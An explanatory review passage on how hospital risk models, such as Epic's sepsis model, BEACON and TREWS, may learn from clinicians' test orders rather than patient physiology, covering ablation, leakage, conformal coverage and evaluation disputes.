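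A more demanding comparison removes the results of every test at once. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues did this in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (2021), using billing records from 42.9 million admissions to 973 hospitals in the United States between 2013 and 2018. The records listed what staff had done, under 36,089 different charges, but contained no laboratory values, vital signs or doctors' notes.

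One sample bill, for a patient with a heart attack, includes an electrocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, two troponin tests, two blood cultures, aspirin and the blood thinner heparin. Anyone with medical training could make a fair guess at the diagnosis from that list without seeing any test results.

The researchers trained a neural network on each patient's charges through the end of the first calendar day in hospital. The model also received basic facts such as age, sex and type of insurance, and details of the admission, such as whether it was an emergency. It predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and a stay of a week or more. The researchers compared its scores with those published for a 2018 model by Rajkomar and colleagues, which had access to full electronic health records.

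| Outcome | AUROC, first-day charges | AUROC, full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe the charges model as only modestly worse than the full-record model. That is fair for long stays, where the charges model misranks 18 of every 100 pairs of patients and the full-record model misranks 14. The gap is larger for deaths, where the charges model misranks 11 pairs in 100 and the full-record model misranks 5, less than half as many.

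The two columns also describe different patients in different hospitals. Most of the other differences put the charges model at a disadvantage. It had only half an hour of data for a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m., while the full-record model had 24 hours for every patient. Anonymizing the bills had scrambled the order of events within each day. Rajkomar and colleagues had tuned their model separately to each of two hospitals and used more than 200,000 hours of processor time to search for a good design, whereas each charges model trained in less than a day. The charges model did have far more patients to learn from, since the full-record study covered only 216,221.

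The full-record model had access to orders as well as results, so its 0.95 does not measure the value of physiology alone. Much of the charges model's 0.89 has little to do with doctors' suspicions. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues found that basic facts about the patient and the admission captured most of the signal before they added any charges. A 90-year-old who arrives as an emergency is more likely to die than a 30-year-old who comes in for a planned operation, whatever the doctors order on the first day.

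The researchers also trained one model on heart attack admissions alone and another on all admissions, then tested both on heart attack patients from 2018. The specialised model did better, although fewer than one in a hundred admissions was for a heart attack. One explanation is that a troponin order helps distinguish heart attack patients from others but does little to predict which of them will die, since nearly all heart attack patients have the test ordered. A model trained only on heart attacks can instead learn from departures from the usual care.

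That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. A specialised model trained on laboratory values might also beat a general one, because the same blood pressure can mean different things in different diseases. The researchers also identified the heart attack patients from a billing category that hospitals finalise after discharge, so a hospital using the specialised model on the first day would need another way to select patients.

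### Using an orders-only model as a baseline

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues concluded from their results that a model meant to guide doctors should first outperform a model that uses only data on what clinicians have done. A model that can't do so may only be reflecting the doctor's own judgment, and its advice could be confusing. Suppose a doctor orders a scan because she fears a blood clot in the lung, and the scan is clear. She can now rule out the clot, but a model that relies on the order will still rate the patient as high-risk.

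The published scores of 0.89, 0.71 and 0.82 are poor baselines for another hospital, because AUROC depends on the mix of patients. A developer would do better to build an orders-only model from the same patients, with the same outcome, the same cut-off time and the same type of algorithm as the full model. Age and other background facts belong in all the models, so that orders don't get credit for them. If B stands for background facts, O for orders and R for results, two differences are informative:

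signal in orders alone = AUROC(B + O) − AUROC(B)

loss from removing orders = AUROC(B + O + R) − AUROC(B + R)

A third difference, AUROC(B + O + R) − AUROC(B + O), measures how much the test results improve prediction when the orders are already known. It is the closest of the three to the standard that Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues propose. Even a large gain wouldn't show that the model helps anyone, because the doctor has usually seen the results too.

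Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues point out that a model can fall short of the baseline and still help a hospital plan staffing. They also suggest comparing a model based on doctors' actions with one that analyzes scans directly. If the doctor's actions after a chest scan suggest low risk but the scan model predicts high risk, either the model or the doctor is probably wrong about the image, and someone should look at it again.

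### Orders and values in the same patients

A 2026 preprint avoids the mismatch between patient groups by comparing orders and values within a single population. Its sample is 305,732 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a research database of patients from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. About a fifth of the admissions included time in intensive care. The researchers trained one model on test-ordering patterns, one on laboratory values and vital signs, and one on both, then tested all three on about 45,800 admissions they had set aside.

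| Outcome | Ordering patterns | Laboratory and vital-sign values | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.905 | 0.932 | 0.934 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.702 | 0.705 | 0.705 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.888 |
| Sepsis | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.926 |

*AUROC on the set-aside admissions.*

Ordering patterns alone predicted every outcome except kidney injury nearly as well as the values did. These figures come from LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees. With logistic regression, ordering patterns predicted sepsis slightly better than the values did (0.902 against 0.897), so which of the two predicts better can depend on the type of model.

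The sepsis and kidney injury results raise a concern because doctors' actions help determine who counts as having these conditions. Doctors diagnose acute kidney injury largely from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood, so the record can miss the injury in a patient whose creatinine nobody rechecked. The researchers therefore removed creatinine orders from the inputs, and the ordering model's AUROC for kidney injury fell only from 0.835 to 0.833. For sepsis, they removed the entries showing antimicrobial drugs, and the AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.897. Most of the ordering signal seems to have come from elsewhere in the record. However, the check changed only the inputs, and the labels still depended on who got tested and treated.

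Removing the antimicrobial entries also lowered the values model's score for sepsis from 0.923 to 0.915. That model's inputs must therefore have included some information about prescribing, so its score does not measure physiology alone. LightGBM can also learn directly from blanks, so a model trained only on results can still detect which tests doctors ordered unless developers fill or hide the blanks.

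The ordering model predicted deaths similarly well at different times. Its AUROC was 0.916 for patients admitted at night and 0.901 for those admitted by day, and it was 0.910 on weekdays and 0.892 at weekends. The model is therefore unlikely to have relied mainly on night-time or weekend staffing.

The researchers also found an AUROC of 0.912 for predicting death among patients with no recorded chronic illness, and concluded that chronic disease does not explain the ordering signal. But many of these patients probably had unrecorded chronic illnesses, which weakens that conclusion. The data list diabetes in only 6.4% of admissions, which seems far too low for American hospital patients with a median age of 61.

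### When the inputs stop

The result of any such comparison depends on how much of the hospital stay the model's inputs cover. If they include a patient's last hours, the order count will include the burst of tests that often precedes a death, and the model will appear to predict a death that the staff could already see happening.

Ramadan and Liu (2025) predicted hospital deaths among 180,640 patients from diagnosis codes for the same admission, which hospitals assign for billing after the patient leaves or dies. Logistic regression achieved an AUROC of 0.976, and the most important codes included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. This is temporal leakage, because the codes would not be available during the admission. Ramadan and Liu also reviewed 92 studies that used MIMIC data to predict events within an admission, and found that 37 had used diagnosis codes from the same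 admission.

Orders are easier to handle because they usually have timestamps, so developers can stop counting at a fixed hour. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) describes a model that uses counts of how often patients had tests such as lactate and creatinine in their first 24 hours of intensive care. Its developers included the counts to capture how intensively staff were treating each patient.

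The cut-off excludes later events, but by the end of a day in intensive care the staff have usually formed a clear view of how ill a patient is, and the counts reflect that view.

### Unreliable uncertainty for heavily tested patients

The 2026 preprint on ordering patterns also shows that patients with many tests can receive misleading estimates of uncertainty. It uses conformal prediction, which gives each patient a set of plausible outcomes instead of a single answer. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, the set might contain "survives", "dies" or both. The developer uses data from past patients to choose a cut-off so that the sets contain the true outcome for a chosen share of people, here 90%.

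The sets met the target on average but not in every group. The researchers divided patients into four groups of similar size by how much testing they had. The sets for death contained the true outcome 99.2% of the time in the least-tested group, 96.8% and 89.1% in the next two, and 74.1% in the most-tested group. These four figures average 89.8%, so a hospital that checked only the overall rate would have seen nothing wrong. The sets for sepsis contained the true outcome 75.0% of the time in the most-tested group.

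This happens because the same cut-off applies to very different patients. Most people with few tests survive, and their outcomes are easy to predict. Their near-perfect coverage offsets the errors among heavily tested patients, whose outcomes are much less certain. With a separate cut-off for each group, coverage for death was between 89.8% and 90.3% in all four groups.

*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and Shi) reports a similar gap in GOSSIS, a dataset of intensive care patients. Standard prediction sets reached 90% coverage overall but only 82% in a group with few missing measurements. The paper attributes such gaps partly to differences between groups of patients, which separate cut-offs for each group can correct. The rest comes from changes within a group between the hospital that supplied the calibration data and the hospital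 that uses the model. Separate cut-offs don't correct for those changes, so a correction that works in Boston may fail elsewhere.

The same caution applies to the AUROCs. The preprint's models were tested mainly on patients from the same hospital as the training data, so their scores give little indication of how ordering patterns would transfer. Results on intensive care data from other hospitals are hard to interpret because the patients differ as well as the ordering habits. In the preprint's sample from eICU, a database covering more than 200 American hospitals, 8.8% of patients died in hospital, compared with 2.3% in the Boston sample. A change in a model's performance between the two samples could come from the patients or from the ordering habits.

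### A preregistered test that found little loss

Another 2026 study tested the claim that sepsis models mostly learn how intensively staff are treating a patient. The researchers registered their hypothesis and their thresholds for success on 11 March 2026, before they had access to any data. Preregistration matters because a care-process signal can be defined in many defensible ways, and a researcher who tried several could pick the one that gave the most striking result.

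The main analysis covered 65,241 adult intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV and had four parts:

- whether different definitions of sepsis identified the same patients;
- how much performance fell when the researchers removed measures of care intensity from the inputs;
- how well those measures predicted sepsis by themselves;
- how easily artificial records that matched only the pattern of care could be told apart from real ones.

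None of the four confirmed the hypothesis. Biological inputs predicted sepsis with an AUROC of 0.901, and removing the care-intensity measures lowered the AUROC by only 0.003. Alone, these measures reached 0.660 in logistic regression, below the registered threshold of 0.70. A more flexible tree-based model reached 0.729, which would have passed, but the researchers had named logistic regression as the primary model, so the hypothesis was still not confirmed. The tree-based score suggests that the measures contain patterns that a simple weighted sum can't capture.

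The researchers then repeated the analysis on other databases as an exploratory step. In eICU, with 136,864 stays at 208 hospitals, removing care intensity lowered performance by 0.076, more than 25 times the drop in Boston. They suggest that the Boston result may be specific to academic hospitals with very ill patients.

That is one possibility, but a pool of 208 hospitals also differs from a single hospital in other ways. If some hospitals see more sepsis and also order more tests for everyone, a patient's order count would help identify the hospital and therefore predict the risk of sepsis, even if no doctor ordered tests according to how ill the patient looked. Order counts would also add more to the predictions if the records contained fewer vital signs or laboratory values. To separate these explanations, researchers could repeat the removal test within each hospital and see whether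 the loss persists.

The study also found that clinical definitions of sepsis and the definition American hospitals use for quality reporting often picked out different patients. On average, of every 100 patients who met at least one of two definitions, about 32 met both in the Boston data and about 20 did in the databases from several hospitals. Two models built to predict sepsis may therefore be predicting different outcomes.

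### Why the studies seem to clash

The ordering-pattern preprint and the preregistered study both used MIMIC-IV, and both found a similarly small loss in AUROC when the orders were removed. In the preprint, the AUROC for sepsis fell by 0.002, from 0.926 with both kinds of input to 0.924 without the ordering patterns. The loss in the preregistered study was 0.003. Care-process signals still look powerful in the preprint, where ordering patterns alone reached an AUROC of 0.912 for sepsis, but unimportant in the preregistered study.

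Test orders can predict deterioration well on their own and still add no information beyond a patient's breathing rate. In a hypothetical ward, nurses measure the breathing rate of all 1,000 patients, 100 of whom later deteriorate. Of those 100, 80 are breathing fast, compared with 90 of the other 900. Doctors order a blood-gas test for nine in ten of the fast breathers, whether or not they later deteriorate, and for nobody else. So 72 of the 100 patients who deteriorate have an order, as do 81 of the 900 who don't.

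| Inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Blood-gas order only | 0.815 |
| Breathing rate only | 0.850 |
| Both | 0.850 |

The order predicts deterioration almost as well as the breathing rate does because it closely tracks the breathing rate. Among fast breathers, 47% deteriorate whether or not they have an order, so adding the order to a model that already includes the breathing rate does not improve its predictions. Researchers could therefore truthfully report both that orders contain most of the predictive signal and that a model predicts just as well without them.

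Overlap doesn't explain all of the difference between the two studies. Ordering patterns alone had an AUROC of 0.912 in the preprint, while care intensity reached at most 0.729 in the preregistered study's Boston data. The most likely reason is that the studies included different patients. The preprint included admissions from the whole hospital, where an order count easily separates someone in intensive care from someone recovering on a ward after a routine hip replacement. The preregistered study included only intensive care stays, where staff monitor nearly everyone closely, so the amount of testing distinguishes patients less well.

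The inputs also differed, because the preprint's ordering model had information about antimicrobial drugs, which doctors give when they suspect infection. But the model's AUROC was still 0.897 without this information, so it accounts for only a small part of the gap.

The two older studies measured other things again, as the table shows.

| Study | Patients | Care-process inputs | Comparison | Outcome |
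|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agniel and colleagues | All patients at two hospitals | Timing of one type of test | Result of the same test | Three-year survival |
| Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues | Inpatients at 973 hospitals | All first-day charges, including drugs | Full records of other patients | Death, readmission, long stay |
| 2026 preprint on ordering patterns | All types of admission at one hospital | Patterns across many tests | Values in the same patients | Death, readmission, kidney injury, sepsis |
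| 2026 preregistered study | Intensive care stays, mainly at one hospital | Measures of care intensity | Biological inputs in the same patients | Sepsis |

The choice of outcome can favour one kind of signal over the other. Sepsis-3, the definition that the preregistered study used for its main AUROC, combines suspected infection with signs of failing organs. Researchers identify failing organs largely from laboratory values and vital signs, so a model with access to those measurements has part of the definition among its inputs, which favours biological signals. Researchers usually identify suspected infection from cultures and antibiotics, which favours care-process signals. Death in hospital has neither problem, although treatment can still affect it.

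### What ablation can and cannot show

Ablation, which means removing a group of inputs and then retraining or retesting the model, is a good way to test whether the remaining inputs can predict as well in the same kind of patients. The Boston results suggest that they can. A similar hospital could leave order counts out of its sepsis model and lose almost no performance, which would be sensible if its ordering habits were likely to change. The eICU result suggests that the loss can be much larger elsewhere.

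The original model may have relied on the orders even if the loss is small. Suppose doctors on the invented ward order a blood gas for exactly the patients who breathe fast. The two columns are now identical, so one model could rely entirely on breathing rate and another entirely on the order, and both would have an AUROC of 0.85. If the developer deletes the orders and retrains, the new model will rely on breathing rate and also score 0.85, so the ablation shows no loss in either case. But if the ward starts testing everyone, as Hospital B did, only the model that relied on orders fails.

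The preprint contains a real example of a model using information that it could predict almost as well without. The researchers calculated Shapley values, which divide the credit for each prediction among the inputs. For patients with both abnormal values and heavy testing, ordering patterns received 40.6% of the credit for the sepsis predictions and measured values received 30.3%. But removing ordering patterns and retraining the model lowered the overall AUROC by only 0.002.

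A developer can check whether a particular model relies on test orders by shuffling the order columns among patients without retraining it. If performance drops, the model was using those columns. However, shuffling creates impossible records, such as a lactate result with no lactate order, and a model may behave oddly on records unlike any in its training data.

A large loss is also hard to interpret by itself. It shows that the orders held information missing from the other inputs. That information could be a nurse's well-founded worry, which might be worth keeping in the model. It could also be the hospital's identity, which might stop being predictive at a new hospital, or part of the outcome's definition, which would make the model look better than it is.

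Ablation also does not show whether a model can warn doctors before they suspect anything, because the remaining test results exist only where a doctor ordered the test. Researchers have to check that separately, on predictions made before a recognition proxy, as they have done with the sepsis alert from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records.

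## Hospital warning systems observed in use

Hospitals install sepsis and deterioration alarms so that staff learn about a patient's decline sooner. Several studies have therefore checked whether the alarms go off before staff act on their own suspicions.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research linking each hour's delay in sepsis treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. American quality measures also reward early treatment, so doctors often act before a patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis.

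### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The first version was a logistic regression that Epic had trained on records from three health care organisations. Its inputs included antibiotics, and it gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes.

Outside researchers could not reproduce Epic's own test results. In 2021 a team at the University of Michigan reported an AUROC of 0.63. According to Dutta and colleagues' summary of that study, alerts at a score of 6 or more caught 33% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the flagged patients had it. Results elsewhere varied with the definition of sepsis, and one group that identified cases from diagnosis codes found an AUROC of 0.83.

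When another study criticised the timing of the alerts, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that each organisation chooses its own alert threshold and that a lower one gives earlier alerts. That is true of any risk score, but a lower threshold also produces more false alarms. The choice of threshold can't explain a poor AUROC, which doesn't depend on it.

### Predictions made before the first order

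*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the model's performance came from predictions made after staff had acted. The study covered 77,582 adult hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis.

The study treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests as signs that clinicians had recognized sepsis. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. In 84.8% of hospital stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The median lead was 55 minutes for antibiotics, 46 for blood cultures and 43 for lactate tests.

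An alert fires the first time a score crosses the threshold, so Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score before a cut-off time. They then moved the cut-off earlier.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

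The first row includes scores from after patients developed sepsis, so it is only an upper bound. In the last row, 5% of flagged patients went on to have sepsis, almost exactly the rate among all patients, so an alert at that stage gave doctors no reason to worry more.

The model's AUROC varied with the type of order. It was 0.61 for predictions made before an order for fluids and 0.53 before an order for blood cultures. It was 0.49 before the first diagnostic order (lactate or cultures) and 0.55 before the first treatment order (antibiotics or fluids). Kamran and colleagues took the difference as a sign that the model was benefiting from doctors' intuition. They also noted that diagnostic orders tend to come first, which makes the prediction harder for any model.

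Moving the cut-off earlier also leaves the model with less information. Patients with sepsis had a median of 79 laboratory and medication orders when they met the criteria, but 22 at the first sign of treatment. Kamran and colleagues therefore divided these patients into five groups by the number of orders they had at that first sign. In every group, the model did worse before treatment than before the criteria were met, though the gap narrowed as the number of orders rose.

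They also built a comparison model that used no orders, only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and information from past visits. This is roughly the reverse of the orders-only baseline that Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues recommended. The comparison model's AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 before the criteria were met to 0.51 before treatment, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15.

The larger drop in the Epic model fits the idea that it relied on orders. But a model that didn't use orders had a drop more than half as large, so much of the Epic model's drop probably reflects how hard it is to predict sepsis that early. This split is only approximate, because differences in AUROC can't be divided exactly among causes and nurses may check vital signs more often in patients who worry them.

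### What an AUROC below 0.5 means

The 95% confidence interval around 0.47 ran from 0.46 to 0.48, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a result below 0.5. Such a result means that patients who later developed sepsis tended to have slightly lower peak scores than patients who did not. It doesn't show that a low score is a warning sign, or that a hospital could get useful predictions by reversing the scores.

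One possible reason is that the method compares patients' highest scores over periods of different lengths. Suppose a model produces a random number every 20 minutes. A patient who develops sepsis has three hours of scores before the cut-off, or 9 numbers, and a patient who doesn't has nine hours, or 27 numbers. Each of the 36 numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the patient with sepsis has the highest number only a quarter of the time. This useless model would have an AUROC of 0.25.

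At Michigan, patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission, while the other patients stayed in hospital for a median of 86 hours. Real scores change slowly, so the effect would be much weaker than in the example, but it could easily account for a few hundredths. It would also have affected the comparison model. The safest reading of 0.47 is that the peak score didn't usefully rank patients before staff acted.

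The recognition proxies are imperfect too. A quarter of the antibiotic orders came more than 11 hours before the patient met the criteria, and some of those were probably for something else, such as preventing infection after surgery. In those cases the cut-off discards predictions made while nobody suspected sepsis, which could make the model look worse than it was. Conversely, a doctor may suspect sepsis for some time before ordering anything.

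### The updated model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests at three sites.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version at four health systems that had retrained it locally. They used its live scores from 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays, and defined sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria. For the stricter test, they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

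| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians' first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score that flags 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before first order, for correct alerts | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

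The stricter test lowered the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.03. At Michigan, where the first version had fallen to 0.47, the second version still had an AUROC of 0.80.

A hospital that copies another's alarm threshold may miss more sepsis cases than it expects. A threshold of 37 would flag 60% of cases at Emory, but Michigan would have to set it at 14 to flag the same share. Wong and colleagues found that the model performed better at hospitals where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department. That share was 71.5% at Emory and 38.9% at Michigan. They think the model is better at detecting infections that patients arrive with than those that develop on a ward.

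False alarms remained common. At the 60% setting, staff would have to assess between four and eight flagged patients for every one who had sepsis. If each 15-minute score counted separately, as it might for a nurse who receives repeated alerts, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours, and 24 to 69 for each one followed by sepsis within four hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the rest were still false.

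Epic also advises hospitals to disregard the model's scores from the first hour after arrival if the patient has no complete blood count, because these scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a complete blood count. The AUROCs do not cover these patients, who made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan.

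### Why the stricter test made so little difference

Part of the explanation is that the second version is a better model. Wong and colleagues also ran the first version in the background on the same patients. Before patients met the sepsis criteria, the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems. The second version did better at every site, both before patients met the criteria and before clinicians' first order.

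The new version's inputs still include drugs and procedures, so its success doesn't come from avoiding care-process signals altogether. The studies also differed in ways that favoured the new version.

Kamran and colleagues studied only inpatients, whereas Wong and colleagues included people who visited the emergency department and went home. Most of those people are easy to tell apart from someone developing sepsis, so including them raises the AUROC. Dutta and colleagues found a large effect of this kind when they tested the second version on 198,494 visits and stays at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States, where 68.1% of patients went home from the emergency department. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients who went from the emergency department to a hospital bed.

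The result also depends on how sepsis onset is defined. Dutta and colleagues repeated Kamran's analysis and reported no significant loss of performance before treatment. But they dated Sepsis-3 onset from the first qualifying culture or antibiotic order, so their main analysis had already left out most predictions made after those orders, and excluding the rest could hardly change the result. They did find a small drop with the definition used for hospital quality reporting, which dates onset from vital signs and organ function.

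The AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell much further, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order. The area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of how many alerts are correct, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. The drop in AUROC makes "no significant loss" too strong a summary, but it doesn't show by itself that the model relied on signs of doctors' suspicions, because both changes could arise if the patients left in the analysis were sicker on average.

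The choice of onset can't fully explain Wong's results. In Oregon, the median warning time for correct alerts was 10.3 hours when measured to the sepsis criteria and 3.4 hours when measured to the first order, yet the AUROC fell only from 0.85 to 0.82 under the stricter test. However, at least a quarter of the correct alerts there gave essentially no warning before the first order.

Live alerts might also have inflated the results. If an alert prompts a doctor to send cultures and give antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to count as having sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that sepsis rates didn't change noticeably when the hospitals switched versions. Dutta's study is more reassuring, because no clinician at Mass General Brigham saw the scores and the AUROC was still 0.89.

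Together, these studies show that the second version can often identify at-risk patients before staff place orders that indicate they suspect sepsis. It is less certain how well it does this among patients already ill enough to be hospitalized.

### Counting patients or counting predictions

All the headline figures above come from one peak score per patient. A doctor on a ward instead sees a series of scores, each of which may or may not call for action at that moment. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the second version both per patient and per score on 31,951 visits and stays at three hospitals near Boston, again without showing clinicians the scores.

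The per-patient analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. It gave an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. In the other analysis, for each hour of the stay, the researchers took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed in the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

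Tuttle and colleagues argue that the per-patient method makes the model look better than it is. The method ignores false alerts that patients with sepsis set off long before onset. Patients without sepsis also had a median stay of only 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alarm. The difference in observation time therefore improved the model's results here, whereas the long stays of Michigan's inpatients may have worsened its results there.

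Wong and colleagues found a much smaller penalty when they counted individual predictions, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon. One likely reason for the difference is that the Boston hospitals used Epic's general version without retraining it on their own patients. Another may be that comparing patients at the same hour of their stay removes any advantage a model gains from sepsis being most common soon after arrival. At the Boston hospitals, 72.4% of cases began within 12 hours.

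Silencing alerts for eight hours lowered the hourly AUROC further, to 0.53, because many patients who developed sepsis had set off an alert earlier in their stay, which silenced the one closer to onset. This figure somewhat understates the system's usefulness, since staff would have received the earlier alert, but that alert might be of little help if they had dismissed it as false.

Epic says that local retraining addresses such problems. Responding to a meta-analysis of decision-support tools, a spokesperson told the health care journalist Anuja Vaidya that most of the studies concerned first-generation models, and pointed to the 2026 validation at four health systems. That is a fair reply to anyone who applies Kamran's 0.47 to the current product, but false alarms were also frequent at the four systems that had retrained the model.

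### A risk score that fell as blood tests aged

Studies that reduce a patient's stay to one peak score can miss errors that develop over hours. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes MedLog, a standard format for recording each prediction a medical model makes, its inputs and, where possible, what happened next. One trial site was the intensive care unit of the University Hospital of Bern, where a model called BEACON recalculates each patient's risk of circulatory or respiratory failure every five minutes. Over 114 days, MedLog stored 223,840 BEACON predictions for 212 admissions.

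Doctors had already complained about the alarms BEACON raised soon after admission. In the log, 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, and these early alarms were about as frequent in patients who stayed stable as in those who later deteriorated. Staff already pay close attention to newly admitted patients, so the hospital stopped sending doctors these alarms.

The log also revealed a fault that nobody at the bedside had noticed. Noori and colleagues examined predictions made in the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed, when the predicted risk should be high. The average predicted risk was 0.18 if the last lactate measurement was less than two hours old, but 0.01 if it was more than 22 hours old. A nurse who saw the score fall might conclude that the patient was recovering when the blood test was out of date.

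Noori and colleagues conclude that BEACON partly uses a recent test as a sign that clinicians are concerned. That is probably right, but the comparison is observational. Doctors measure lactate less often in patients who look stable, and some of those patients may really have been well until shortly before they collapsed. A more direct check would be to change only the age of the lactate result in one patient's record and run the model again.

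BEACON's developers looked for this weakness before deployment. They resampled old records so that the measurements came at regular intervals, and found only a minor effect. But their definition of circulatory failure required a lactate level above 2 mmol/L, along with low blood pressure or drugs to support the circulation. When a lactate or blood pressure measurement was missing, they couldn't tell whether the circulation had failed, so they labelled that moment "ambiguous" and left it out of training and testing.

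The laboratory results were likely to be old at those moments, which means the developers had removed most of the cases in which the fault would appear. On the ward, BEACON had to score every patient every five minutes, including patients whose lactate nobody had measured since the previous day.

BEACON may also affect how often doctors order the tests it depends on. Noori and colleagues compared the four hours after a new circulatory alarm with other four-hour periods in the same patients' stays. The chance of a lactate test was 74% after an alarm and 60% in the comparison periods. After adjustment for the time since the last test, patients got their next test after an alarm at 1.84 times the comparison rate (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62).

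Doctors may have ordered the extra tests to check the alarm. But a drop in blood pressure can both set off the alarm and worry the doctor, who would then have ordered the test anyway. Comparing two periods in the same patient rules out permanent differences between patients, but not a change in the patient's condition just before the alarm.

The hospital is running BEACON within a randomised trial in which two parts of the intensive care unit alternate between periods with and without its alerts. The trial mainly tests whether the alerts reduce deaths within 28 days and the severity of organ failure. The log covers only patients whose doctors received alerts. If the hospital also calculates BEACON's scores during the other periods without showing them to doctors, researchers could compare testing after real alerts with testing after alerts that nobody saw.

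### The dispute over TREWS

Doctors' existing suspicions can also distort studies of whether an alarm saves lives. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis alert that asks clinicians to evaluate the patient and confirm or dismiss the alarm. In a 2022 evaluation, its developers found that patients with sepsis were less likely to die when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when the alert was not confirmed in that time.

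Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, objected that a doctor who already suspects sepsis will be quick both to confirm an alert and to treat the patient. The alert would then seem to have prompted treatment that the doctor was about to give anyway. A busy ward could instead delay both the response to the alert and the treatment.

To illustrate the problem, researchers replaced TREWS with coin flips in the records of more than 650,000 emergency visits at two health systems. They flipped an imaginary coin repeatedly from the time each patient arrived and issued an "alert" at the first head. They then assigned 60% of the patients who already had a lactate result above 1 mmol/L to a "prompt" group, and everyone else to a comparison group. Like the developers of TREWS, they analysed only patients with sepsis who received antibiotics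 after the alert.

In one health system, 3.3% of the prompt group and 6.4% of the others died in hospital. In the other system, the rates were 3.6% and 5.1%. Adjusting for age, other illnesses and severity did not remove the difference, but adjusting for whether the patient had a lactate result did. The meaningless alert had appeared to save lives because doctors had begun investigating one group earlier than the other.

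The developers replied in Adams, Henry and Saria (2022), *Addressing the 'coin flip model' and the role of 'process of care'*. They argued that the coin-flip experiment shows bias only if clinicians respond to real alerts as Nemati and colleagues assumed, with a prompt response depending heavily on an existing lactate result. They expected clinicians to ignore an alert that went off at random.

In their own data, they also found that 73.6% of patients with a prompt confirmation had a lactate order before the alert, compared with 64.6% of the others. For blood cultures, the figures were 70.1% and 51.4%. The groups differed in the direction Nemati and colleagues had predicted, but by much less than in the coin-flip experiment, where every patient in the prompt group had a lactate result.

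Adams and colleagues then repeated their analysis, adjusting for earlier orders for lactate tests, cultures and fluids, the time of day, and how busy the unit was. Prompt confirmation was still associated with a death rate 2.73 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 4.52). This difference was somewhat smaller than in the original evaluation.

This is a good answer to the claim that the original result was probably "severely biased", but it does not fully address the concern behind that claim. The developers concede that nobody can measure a doctor's suspicion directly, and doctors may be much more worried about one patient than about another with the same orders. Both sides also had commercial ties. Nemati and Shashikumar had co-founded the start-up Healcisio, and Saria listed an affiliation with the company Bayesian Health.

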